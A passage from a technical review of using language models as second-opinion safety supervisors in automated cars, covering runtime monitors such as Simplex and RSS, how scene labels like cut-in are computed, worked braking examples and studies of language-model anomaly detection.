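# Language models as second-opinion safety supervisors in driving, called when a scene label such as cut-in or high speed appears

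## The driving system and the proposed supervisor

Software in an automated car turns sensor readings into steering and braking. One part of it, the planner, chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many designs add a supervisor, a separate component that checks the planner's output while the car drives and may issue a warning, veto the plan or replace it. One proposal is to use a large language model as the supervisor. These models read and write text and, in most driving work, also take in images. They are slow and costly to run, so the car calls the model only when other software has given the current traffic a risky scene label, such as "cut-in" or "high speed". The model then gives a second opinion on the planned manoeuvre. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of this exact design, and most of the evidence comes from similar designs.

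### From sensors to steering

*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual driving software as a stack of modules, each working on the output of the one before. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to produce a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where those objects will go next, including whether a nearby vehicle is about to change lane. Planning chooses a behaviour, such as keeping the lane, and then computes a trajectory, a series of points for the car to follow. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

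Errors also pass down the stack. If perception misses a stopped lorry, the planner may produce a trajectory that would be sensible if the lorry weren't there. Planners can also fail when perception is correct. In *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a set of simulated driving tests, a driving model called TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to continue into it at full speed. A supervisor that works from the same object list could catch that plan, but it would need to check the camera images itself to catch the missed lorry.

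Newer systems merge the modules. An end-to-end network maps raw sensor data directly to a trajectory or steering commands, which leaves fewer intermediate outputs to inspect. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has kept some of these outputs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large model that outputs objects and road maps along with trajectories, and a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law.

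### Monitors beside the planner

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. Engineers have a monitor compare a system's behaviour with a written specification while the system runs, rather than prove every property in advance (Ferrando, 2025, *Watchdogs and Oracles*).

The classic way to let a monitor intervene is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a switch between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with an engineer who has a fast sorting program too complicated to verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The engineer runs the fast program with a timer and checks in a single pass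 that the list is in order. If the answer is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The Boeing 777 uses a similar principle, backing up its sophisticated flight controller with a second one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

Driving commands are harder to check than sorted lists. The switch in Simplex rejects any command that might take the system out of the region where the simple controller can still keep it stable, and lets the rest through without having to establish that they are correct.

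*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for cars. A lidar-based detector, proven to detect obstacles under certain conditions, runs alongside a learned driving system. When the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. The proof covers stationary obstacles at limited speeds. The original version braked needlessly because it treated an obstacle in the next lane like one directly ahead.

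Simplex depends on a checker and a backup simple enough to verify, so a language model, which is neither simple nor verifiable, fits it poorly. The fallback can stay simple. This is the prepared conservative action (slowing down or stopping) that the car takes when the supervisor rejects a plan. Ferrando goes further and wants enforcement itself to remain formal, with the language model contributing predictions that the monitor can discard. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, makes a different argument for a scheme with a primary system, a guardian that checks it and a fallback. The argument depends entirely on the three failing independently. If they do, and each fails with probability at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². Parts that fail once in a thousand times would then give a whole that fails roughly once in a million.

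The best-known monitor built for traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the observation that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident: in the middle lane of a busy motorway, others can always hit it. They aim instead for a car that never causes one, and formalise five common-sense rules, among them not to hit anyone from behind and not to cut in recklessly. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

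$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the subscript + means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula describes a bad moment. The front car brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$; the rear car goes on accelerating at $a$ for its whole response time $\rho$ and only then brakes, at no less than $b_{\min}$. If the actual gap is shorter than $d_{\min}$, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at $b_{\min}$ or harder once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, provided the assumptions hold.

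The car's behavior depends heavily on these assumptions. If $b_{\max}$ is set to infinity, the car must treat everything ahead as standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLM-CASE* that values cautious enough for ice severely restrict a car on dry asphalt, while values tuned for asphalt are unsafe on ice.

RSS takes little computation, though, so a car can run it in every planning cycle. Intel's software version takes in the object list, checks each object against the car and outputs limits on acceleration. RSS cannot recognise that the traffic lights ahead are cargo on a truck. This is a semantic anomaly, in which familiar objects appear in a misleading arrangement. Researchers proposed language-model monitors for such cases in 2023.

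### Four jobs for a language model

Language models have been used in driving in four roles, and results from one role are weak evidence about another. In the driver role, the model itself produces the trajectory. For example, EMMA, a Waymo research model, maps camera images directly to a planned path.

An adviser guides the planner but leaves the trajectory to it. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a text description of a simulated motorway, including neighbours' relative speeds and the time to collision (the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing), and had it pick a lane. An optimiser then looked for a safe trajectory in that lane. If it found none, GPT-4 chose again, and if every choice failed, the car kept its lane and braked. The optimiser was therefore checking the language model, the reverse of the supervisor design. Yang and colleagues' model classifies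 the road surface and visibility, and these classifications set the limits within which a conventional controller drives. Mobileye describes its slow model as an adult accompanying a young driver, with no direct control of the car. Advisers have a mixed record. *DriveVer* (2026) states that methods such as Senna, which pass high-level actions to a planner, have brought limited improvement in real-world driving.

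A supervisor judges an existing plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes one kind of supervisor, a monitor that compares a driving model's written reasoning with the trajectory the model produced. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes another, in which rules check each plan and a language model helps find a solution when no plan passes.

An offline teacher model helps train the driving system but does not run in the car. *Prompt-Driven Domain Adaptation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving via In-Context RL* (2025) gives the example of VLM-AD, in which a language model supplies reasoning while engineers train the planner, and the finished planner runs without it. Waymo likewise trains large "teacher" models and compresses them into smaller ones that run in the car. This adds no delay while driving, but the teacher is unavailable when the car meets a situation that its training did not cover.

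### Why call the model only on certain scenes

Language models are appealing as supervisors because they have broad knowledge of the world. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside an open lane. The lane is geometrically clear, but the model can still signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Waymo reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. In Yang and colleagues' system, the model delivers a new reading every 2 seconds while the controller acts 20 times a second, so 40 control steps pass between readings. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car covers 60 metres in that time. Running a large model constantly also takes computing power that the car needs for other tasks. A trigger, the rule or learned component that decides when to call the supervisor, could limit the delay and the computing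 load to the moments when supervision matters. AESOP, a 2024 monitor for robots, similarly keeps a lightweight detector running and uses it to decide when to call a language model.

However, "cut-in" and "high speed" are odd labels to use for calling the supervisor, because they mark urgent scenes that aren't necessarily strange. The burning car is strange but leaves time for a large model to assess it. Distance rules already handle the geometry of an ordinary cut-in well, and the cut-in may be over before the model has finished. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safety check that adds delay can make a correct decision useless.

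### One cut-in from start to finish

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway when a van travelling at 20 pulls into its lane 40 metres ahead. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds.

The perception system tracks the van's sideways movement, and a classifier or a simple rule turns on the label "cut-in", which triggers the call to the language model. Software prepares a description of the scene in text, camera frames or both, and adds the planned trajectory, which is to hold speed for a moment and then brake gently. The language model checks the plan against the scene. The images might show roadworks beyond the van, which would explain the lane change and make sudden braking by the van more likely. The model returns "unsafe", and the car replaces the plan with its fallback and slows down.

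The car keeps moving while the model works. If the van holds its speed, braking immediately at 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. If the planner holds the car's speed for 2 seconds before braking, the car needs 2.5 m/s², and after 3 seconds it needs 5 m/s².

RSS produces a result immediately. With the starting values in Intel's *Parameter Discussion* (a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s² and braking between 4 and 8 m/s²), the safe gap at these speeds is 147 metres, but the van left only 40. Nearly every motorway cut-in at such speeds is dangerous by that standard, so the language model has to improve on the RSS result by distinguishing cut-ins the plan can handle from those it can't.

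### Counting benefits and harms

Three quantities determine how many planner failures the design can prevent:

**Share of failures averted = c × d × t**

Here c is coverage, the share of planner failures during which the trigger is on; d is the share of those failures that the model flags as unsafe; and t is the share of flagged failures in which the resulting action comes in time and works.

With invented values of 0.6 for c, 0.7 for d and 0.5 for t, the product is 0.21. Out of 100 planner failures, the trigger is on for 60, the model flags 42, and 21 end well. A perfect model, with a d of 1, would raise that only to 30, because 40 failures never reach the model and half of the warnings still don't help. A checker that examines every trajectory, like Waymo's, always has a c of 1. The label-triggered design accepts lower coverage so that it can use a slow model.

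Multiplying the shares works only if each comes from the right group of cases. The share d concerns real planner failures in labelled scenes, so a model's accuracy on a general set of driving questions can't be used for it. The average response time isn't enough to determine t, because the failures worth preventing may leave the least time to respond.

Against the benefit stands the cost of false alarms, unsafe verdicts on plans that would have caused no harm:

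**Cost = number of false alarms × harm per needless intervention**

If the label appears a million times over the period in which those 100 failures occur, and the model wrongly rejects 1% of harmless plans, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms while averting 21 failures. The supervisor then reduces total harm only if a needless intervention does, on average, less than about one five-hundredth of the harm of a planner failure. Easing off the accelerator probably meets that standard, but an emergency stop with a lorry close behind may not.

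### The test beds

Measuring t properly requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what happens next. Scoring plans against a recording can show whether a model detects a bad plan, but not whether the car would have avoided the danger.

nuPlan tests planners in closed loop on realistic traffic data. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that it lacks a variety of rare events. NAVSIM works from recorded sensor data and is efficient to run, but its evaluation is non-reactive: the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car. Its score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, direction, progress, time to collision and comfort. In *VeriDrive* (2026), a planner reaches 93.40 out of 100 overall and 99.42 on avoiding collisions, which leaves a supervisor little to improve there.

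CARLA is a simulator with artificial sensors and traffic that reacts. Fail2Drive adds 200 routes to it, arranged in 100 pairs and averaging 219 metres each. In each pair, one route contains a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the location and traffic but adds something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally be or a road blocked by hay bales.

CARLA tests often report two scores. The driving score is the share of the route that the car completes, multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in the allotted time without such infractions. On Fail2Drive, the success rate of SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% on the familiar routes to 55.0% on the altered ones. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data had a 95.3%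 success rate on the altered routes, so they are solvable. A supervisor that stops the car in every doubtful case could reduce collisions but also lower the success rate, because a car that never starts moving again doesn't finish its route.

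## How scene labels are computed and what they miss

A scene label such as "cut-in" usually comes from a few rules that compare object tracks with thresholds. Tracking software builds the tracks by linking the object lists from perception over time, so that a van in one frame counts as the same van in the next. The computation is light enough to run in every planning cycle. But researchers wrote most of the published rules to sort recorded drives, where later frames are available, and those frames don't exist yet when the rules run in a moving car.

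### From tracks to tags

*Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) gives a clear example of such rules. The software first tags each vehicle at every moment with simple labels such as "changing lane left" or "in front of ego", where the ego car is the one carrying the sensors. It then searches the recording for tags that occur together in a set order. In a cut-in, another vehicle changes lane on a motorway and becomes the ego car's lead vehicle before completing the lane change, while the ego car stays in its lane.

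The lane-change tag relies on the distance from the other vehicle to the ego car's lane lines, which software estimates from camera images. When this distance changes sign between two samples, the vehicle has crossed the line. The software then searches back through the recording for where the sideways movement started, using a threshold of 0.25 m/s. Speed tags can't rely on a simple acceleration threshold, because sensor noise would trip it. For "accelerating", the software compares the current speed with the lowest speed of the past second. It also requires that the speed doesn't dip in the next second and that the whole manoeuvre adds more than 1 m/s.

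De Gelder and colleagues counted 36 cut-ins in four hours of driving, mostly on motorways. The software found 33 of them and reported three that hadn't happened. Its recall (the share of real events found) and precision (the share of reported events that are real) were both 92%.

City streets need more tags, so *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) adds them for pedestrians, cyclists and crosswalks. It also tags road users as on a collision course if their projected outlines overlap within the next 5 seconds, assuming each keeps a constant speed and turn rate. The method made no mistakes in 30 simulated drives covering three kinds of scenario, though simulated tracks are far cleaner than real ones.

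Other software identifies scenarios from the relations between objects. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a method that converts real-world video into a sequence of graphs and searches the graphs for scenarios. This method is also meant for datasets, and the paper explicitly excludes runtime monitoring.

### The rules in *Why Braking?*

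Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *Why Braking?*, build on the rules of Guo and colleagues to work out why a car in a recording slowed down. Their thresholds are typical of the field:

| Tag | Rule |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | Projected time to collision (TTC) above 3 s: none; 1.5 to 3 s: low; below 1.5 s: high |
| Path overlap | The areas that both road users actually sweep overlap within 1.5 s: high; only within 3 s: low; otherwise none |
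| Distance | Enlarged outlines overlap: very close; under 10 m: close; 10 to 50 m: medium; over 50 m: far |
| Turning | Heading changes by more than 0.17 radians (about 10°): turning; by 0.05 to 0.17 radians: veering |
| Speed | Cruising, standing still, accelerating, decelerating or reversing |
| Relative position and heading | Eight equal sectors around the ego car for position, four for heading |

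If the ego car is slowing or stopped while another road user has at least a low collision risk or path overlap, the software treats that road user as a possible cause of the braking. It converts the pair's tags into a text description, which a language model uses to pick a category such as "cut-in" or "object crossing", not to check a plan.

Wu and colleagues used 700 recordings of city driving as test data and marked 95 cut-ins in them by hand. Rules alone, tuned for the best balance of precision and recall, reached a recall of 0.97 on cut-ins but a precision of only 0.18, which means they flagged four or five other situations for every real cut-in. The version with a language model had a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.48. Both precision figures are far below the 92% on motorways, although the two studies used different data and definitions. Wu and colleagues argue that rule-based filters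 work in simple settings such as motorways but generalise poorly to complex city traffic.

When scene labels trigger the language model, a false label only causes an unnecessary call, since the model can still approve the plan, but a missed label can leave a scene unreviewed. High recall therefore matters, and the rules reach 0.97, but two problems make them hard to use in a car. The path-overlap tag relies on the recorded future, which a live system doesn't have. The rules also missed cases in which the driver had noticed the hazard early and braked gently, because neither risk tag was on at that point. A slow model would have had the most time to respond in those cases.

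### The 14 scenario types of nuPlan

Many planning experiments take their labels from the nuPlan test bed. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues sorted 1,282 hours of driving in four cities into 73 scenario types. They graded entries to the nuPlan planning challenge on 14 of these types. *Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the same 14 types to train and test its planner.

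| Scenario type | Rule |
|---|---|
| Changing lane | Ego car starts a lane change |
| High magnitude speed | Ego car above 9 m/s with low acceleration |
| Low magnitude speed | Ego car between 0.3 and 1.2 m/s with low acceleration |
| High lateral acceleration | Sideways acceleration of 1.5 to 3 m/s² and fast rotation, but no turn |
| Following lane with lead | Both cars above 3.5 m/s, gap under 7.5 m |
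| Stopping with lead | Ego car starts to slow, vehicle ahead within 6 m |
| Behind long vehicle | Vehicle over 8 m long, 3 to 10 m ahead in the same lane |
| Near multiple vehicles | More than six moving vehicles within 8 m, ego car above 6 m/s |
| Stationary in traffic | Ego car still, more than six vehicles within 8 m |
| Starting left turn | Ego car starts to turn left across an intersection |
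| Starting right turn | Ego car starts to turn right across an intersection |
| Starting straight traffic light intersection traversal | Ego car starts to go straight across an intersection with traffic lights |
| Traversing pickup/dropoff | Ego car moves through a pickup or drop-off area |
| Waiting for pedestrian to cross | Pedestrian within 8 m and 1.5 s of the intersection, ego car not yet stopped |

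The label names can mislead. "High magnitude speed" starts at 9 m/s (32 km/h), an ordinary city speed. "Changing lane" refers to the ego car's own lane change, and none of the 14 types is a cut-in by another car. A result on nuPlan's "changing lane" scenes therefore can't be treated as a result on cut-ins.

The labelling method also suits a benchmark better than a trigger. Karnchanachari and colleagues combine simple attributes, such as a vehicle's speed or its presence in two lanes at once, into a database query for each scene type. They check 100 results per type by hand and refine or discard queries that return too many wrong ones. This favours precision over recall, which they call "less relevant" for their purposes, but a trigger with low recall would fail to call the supervisor in many of the scenes it is meant to cover.

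The labels also depend on future data, because the perception software that produces the underlying tracks uses later frames as well as earlier ones. Each query result includes the 10 seconds before and after the matching moment, so an experiment that switched a supervisor on for the whole clip would give it advance warning that no car in traffic could have.

### Confirmation, flicker and hysteresis

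Suppose a car travels at about 9 m/s and its measured speed wavers between 8.9 and 9.1. A "high speed" label with a threshold of 9 m/s would switch on and off, possibly several times a second, and each time it switched on, it could trigger another call to the language model.

One remedy is confirmation, which turns a label on only after its condition has held for a set time. This filters out noise, but it delays every label by that time and misses shorter events. Guo and colleagues criticise an earlier turn detector because it misses quick turns, which end before the time is up, and slow turns, which never exceed the threshold. Their own rule adds up the change of heading from the start of the turn to its end and compares the total with 45°. This works on recordings, but a live system doesn't have the total until the turn is over.

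The other common remedy is hysteresis, which makes a label harder to turn off than to turn on. For example, "high speed" might turn on above 9 m/s and off only below 8 m/s. Hysteresis can also use time. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) applies it this way in a simulated driving system whose language model chooses among trajectories that a conventional planner has already checked. The model is therefore an adviser, not a supervisor. Twenty times a second, software classifies the movement of each nearby road user and sets one of four attention levels, which determine how often the system calls the model. The level can rise immediately but must hold for at least 1 second before it drops. Unlike confirmation, this adds no delay at the start, but it lengthens the period in which the system requests calls.

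Some flicker still gets through. One of Pal's rules raises the level when at least 15% of nearby road users change category between two steps. If six road users are nearby, a single one wavering between two categories is enough to trigger the rule (17%), but if there are seven, it isn't (14%). Pal's system reads positions directly from the simulator, so these settings haven't yet been tested with measurement noise, the main cause of flicker on a real road.

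### A cut-in up to the moment of the label

A tighter cut-in than the one in the previous section shows the drawback of waiting. The ego car drives at 30 m/s. Another car is 25 metres ahead in the next lane, driving at 20 m/s. Its near side is 0.8 metres from the lane line and drifting towards it at 0.8 m/s. The software turns on the label "cut-in" once the car has been over the line for 0.5 seconds.

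If the other car holds its speed, the constant braking that just avoids contact is

$$a = \frac{(\text{closing speed})^2}{2 \times \text{gap}}$$

The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second until the ego car reacts.

| Time | Event | Gap | TTC | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drift is visible | 25 m | 2.5 s | 2 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | Car reaches the line | 15 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
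| 1.5 s | Label "cut-in" turns on | 10 m | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² |

By the time the label appears, the required braking has risen from 2 m/s², a moderate stop, to 5 m/s², a hard one, and the car hasn't yet called the language model. Most of the increase comes after the line is crossed. The label would have appeared at a gap of 15 metres without confirmation, and at 5 metres with a full second of it. At 5 metres, the car would need to brake at 10 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² maximum in Intel's starting values for RSS.

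A label that relies on prediction can come earlier. In Pal's system, a road user counts as "converging" if a straight-line projection over the next 3 seconds passes within 2.5 metres of the ego car's path. The car in the example would drift 2.4 metres in that time and end up 1.6 metres past the line, so it would count as converging at time zero. The TTC bands of Wu and colleagues would also give a low collision risk at time zero, if the projection includes the sideways drift, and a high one just after the car reaches the line. But a car that drifts towards the line and then moves back gets the same label.

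Regulators have also had to decide how much warning is fair. In UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, one condition of the cut-in rule is that the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before a set reference point. In the example, the drift is visible for a full second before the car reaches the line, but a supervisor called only when the car crosses the line can't use that second.

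The example also shows how recorded labels make a trigger's coverage look better than it is. The method of de Gelder and colleagues detects the same lane change at the line, then moves its start back to the beginning of the drift. A study that calculated coverage from those labels would count the first 1.5 seconds as covered, although the trigger in a real car would still be off.

### A state lasts, an event passes

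Besides having different thresholds, the "cut-in" and "high speed" labels differ in duration, since a cut-in is an event that lasts a few seconds and high speed is a state that can last an hour on a motorway.

If software calls the language model only when a label turns on, a high-speed flag triggers one call on the slip road and none for the rest of the journey. Because the flag stays on, every planner failure on that motorway counts as covered under the definition of coverage, even though the model never examines the plans that fail. The flag is useful only if the software repeats the call while the flag is on. At one call every 2 seconds, that is 1,800 calls an hour. De Gelder and colleagues counted 36 cut-ins in four hours, or nine an hour, so a cut-in flag with one call per event would need about one two-hundredth as many.

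A cut-in flag triggers calls close to the possible conflict, but the model may have only one chance to answer correctly. A high-speed flag can trigger a call well before anything goes wrong, but it does almost nothing to pick out risky moments. Calling the model every 2 seconds on an empty motorway is close to the constant supervision that the trigger was meant to avoid. Combining the two flags, for example by requiring a car to drift towards the lane while the ego car is going fast, would reduce both the number of calls and the coverage.

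### Failures that labels miss

If perception doesn't detect a motorcycle, there is no track from which a rule could label its cut-in. All the missed scenarios in the study by de Gelder and colleagues had this cause. In one, another vehicle blocked the view of the cut-in, and in the rest, the vehicles came out of the sensors' blind spot. The false cut-ins came from errors in the estimated lane lines. The planner usually relies on the same tracks and is most likely to fail when they are wrong, which is also when the supervisor may not be called.

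**Hazards without a category.** *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a set of test scenes called SemanticPlan. In one scene, a pedestrian chases a windblown hat into the road. In others, foam boxes spill from an overloaded tricycle into the next lane, or a pedestrian carries a long pole that sweeps across it. A rule for pedestrians near the road might trigger in the hat scene, but probably late, because the hat is an earlier sign of danger than the pedestrian. There is no end to such hazards, so adding a label for each one isn't a solution.

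*Asynchronous Large Language Model Enhanced Planner for Autonomous Driving* shows several cases in which GameFormer, a learned planner, fails in routine city traffic. In one, it misjudges a traffic light and slows down unnecessarily. In another, it stays stopped after the light has turned green, and elsewhere it leaves the drivable area. These failures involve no cut-ins and don't require high speed, so a supervisor that waits for those labels would not be prompted to check the plans.

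A scene label can be correct but irrelevant to the planner's mistake. For example, a car may be going fast while its planner follows an old lane marking through roadworks. The high-speed label triggers a call to the language model, so the failure counts as covered. But if the software describes the scene only in terms of speed and distance, the model has no information about the marking. Coverage is then high, but the model flags a smaller share of failures.

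Karnchanachari and colleagues provide some evidence on how well labels match planners' weaknesses. They scored several planners from 0 to 1 on each scenario type, in closed-loop tests with traffic that reacts to the car. A simple rule-based lane follower scored 0.76 overall but 0.89 in "high magnitude speed" scenes. UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 0.67 overall and 0.90 in those scenes. Both did much worse in "waiting for pedestrian to cross" (0.38 and 0.24, respectively) and "starting right turn" (0.40 and 0.12). So these two planners handled scenes with the high-speed label unusually well. The score includes progress and comfort along with safety, and newer planners may have different weaknesses, but these results suggest that choosing labels by how dangerous they sound could miss the scenes a planner handles badly.

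A scene can also be labeled correctly without testing the skill the label names. According to *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), the planner that won nuPlan's challenge by design cannot change lanes, yet it scores almost perfectly. Following the lane is enough in nearly all of nuPlan's scenes, even though "changing lane" is one of the graded types.

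### Semantic anomalies

Language models are best suited to semantic anomalies, the misleading arrangements of familiar objects mentioned earlier. A camera may correctly detect real traffic lights on the back of a truck, but the car would be wrong to obey them. Rules based on tracks can't label this problem because it doesn't show up in position or speed.

Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) ran the first well-known test of a language model on such cases in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*. They simulated 69 drives in CARLA. Twenty were normal encounters with stop signs or traffic lights. In 16 others the car passed a picture of a stop sign on a billboard or poster, in 18 it met a truck carrying a traffic light, and in 15 a strange object, such as an elephant or an aeroplane, appeared in the next lane. The car had one forward camera and a simple rule-based planner that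 stopped for any sign or red light it detected. According to Elhafsi and colleagues, the edge cases made it stop in unsafe places, including the middle of intersections and the motorway.

Twice per second of driving, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of short phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". The language model was text-davinci-003, a text-only OpenAI model that far stronger ones have since replaced. A prompt asked it four questions about each object on the list: whether it was common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then classified the whole scene as normal or anomalous. Unlike in the label-triggered design, the model ran on a fixed schedule, judged scenes instead of planned trajectories, and had no effect on the car.

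The monitor detected 92% of the anomalies: all the strange objects, 94% of the false stop signs and 84% of the traffic lights on trucks. It also raised an alarm in 22% of the observations with no anomaly in view, and in 46% of those at ordinary traffic lights. At two observations a second, a 22% rate means a false alarm every two to three seconds on average, which would make the monitor useless as a trigger for braking.

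Elhafsi and colleagues scored detection generously. They counted an anomaly as detected if the model flagged it at least once while it was in view, but counted false alarms for each observation. Under these rules, a monitor that flagged 22% of observations at random would also detect about 92% of the anomalies that stay in view for five seconds. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a statistical method that measures how unusual an image looks had almost the same false alarm rate (21%) and detected only 48% of the anomalies.

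Most of the errors came from the object detector, which sometimes reported billboards that weren't there. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced its output with correct descriptions from the simulator, the language model detected every anomaly, and false alarms fell to 8%. But in two cases that the model had got wrong, just changing the order of the objects in the description reversed its answer.

The model rarely detected errors in the description itself. In the normal drives, it raised an alarm in only 9% of cases where the object detector had made an error, and in 42% of cases where the detector was right. SCOD, a method that estimates the detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the errors with a similar false alarm rate (46%). A language model that reads a scene description therefore doesn't make up for missed or misidentified road users. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend combining the two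 kinds of monitor.

In a second experiment in the same study, the language model's flags for unusual scenes gave no useful indication of when a simulated robot arm would fail. The arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while a distracting object of similar shape or colour lay on the table. The model flagged 86% of these scenes, in good agreement with human judgement, but it flagged 113 of the 136 failed attempts (83%) and 103 of the 114 successful ones (90%). A driving supervisor could have the same problem if it judges the scene and not the plan.

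In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) moved from simulation to real images. They collected 12 publicly reported cases that had caused trouble for automated cars, including a truck carrying inactive traffic lights, an advertisement with life-size cyclists on the back of a vehicle, lines of road salt that looked like lane markings, and a traffic officer whose gestures the car couldn't interpret. They closely followed the method of Elhafsi and colleagues, using the same object detector but four newer open-weight language models. Each model's output included a stated confidence that the scene was anomalous.

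Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave a confidence above 50% in 11 of the 12 cases, Mixtral in 10, Nemotron in 9 and Qwen2.5 in 8. The ranking didn't follow model size, since Nemotron is by far the largest of the four, at 70 billion parameters. Confidence also varied between models on individual scenes, and all four were above 50% in only six. For the truck with traffic lights, the classic example, confidence ranged from 18% to 85%. For the traffic officer, one model gave 85% and another gave 5%.

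It is hard to estimate from these numbers how well a supervisor would perform. The set contains no normal scenes, so it gives no false alarm rate, and a program that called every image anomalous would have scored perfectly. Loukas and colleagues also gave the object detector a list of phrases to look for that included one for each of the 12 cases, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". In most cases, then, someone had already named the anomaly before the language model received the description. On the road, nobody knows in advance which phrase to add. Models that take in images directly could avoid this step, and both studies suggest trying them next.

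### What broader labels cost

Broader labels can solve the coverage problem for moving hazards. Software could call the model for any pedestrian near the road, any vehicle on a converging path and any sudden change of speed, without needing a name for the hat or the foam boxes. Pal's system already works this way. It looks for a projected path that comes close to the ego car's, so it doesn't need a "cut-in" category.

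Objects that are merely out of place are harder to detect. Pal wants the system's novelty score to respond to things like a mattress on a motorway or a pedestrian on a freeway, but at present the score only counts road users that have just changed their pattern of movement. A mattress lying still beside the car's path has no pattern of movement to change, so it wouldn't raise the score.

Broader rules catch more cut-ins but also call the language model more often. Based on the results of Wu and colleagues, the broad rules would find 97 out of 100 real cut-ins and produce about 540 labels in all, while the narrower classification would find 85 and produce about 177. Finding the additional 12 cut-ins would therefore take roughly 360 extra calls, or 30 each. This is only an illustration, because the narrower classification itself used a language model and so couldn't serve as a low-compute trigger.

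Pal's system makes no calls at the lowest attention level. At the next level, for example when a vehicle has stopped ahead, it requests one call a second. A nearby pedestrian or a converging vehicle raises the rate to four requests a second, and an active safety rule raises it to 20. But a new call can start only when the last one has finished, and in Pal's tests on a single consumer graphics card each call took at least 8.4 seconds. The model therefore runs continuously whenever the level is above the lowest, and broader labels can't add checks during that time. They can even delay an urgent check, if a call about a harmless parked car is still running when a child steps into the road.

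Pal plans to compare this risk-based schedule with calls at fixed intervals but has not yet reported results. The comparison matters because the broadest possible label would always be on, and the model would then be called at fixed intervals.

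## Deciding when to call the model

Calling the model at fixed intervals can't miss a hazard just because no scene label covers it, but the call can come late. With one call every 2 seconds, the delay before the model starts processing a hazard that appears at a random moment is 1 second on average and 2 seconds at worst. Other triggers are designed to time calls better, but each misses some kinds of hazard.

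| Trigger | What goes in | What the software computes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene label | Object tracks | Whether speeds and distances cross set thresholds | Hazards without a label; labels that come on late |
| Fixed interval | A clock | Time since the last call | Calls on empty roads; hazards that arise between calls |
| Scene complexity | Camera images or map | A score for how complicated the scene is | Urgent conflicts on simple roads |
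| Planner uncertainty | The planner's candidate trajectories | How far they spread, or how sure the planner is | A planner that is confidently wrong |
| Distance from familiar scenes | A numerical summary of the scene | Distance to stored ordinary scenes | Ordinary-looking danger; odd but harmless scenes |
| Rejection by a checker | Planned trajectory and object list | Whether the plan leads to a collision or breaks a rule | Anything missing from the object list; rejection too late to help |
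| Learned gate | Internal features of the driving system | How likely a call is to improve the driving | A different model, or scenes unlike the training set |

Researchers have mostly tested these triggers with language models in the adviser or driver role, not with supervisors.

### Scene complexity

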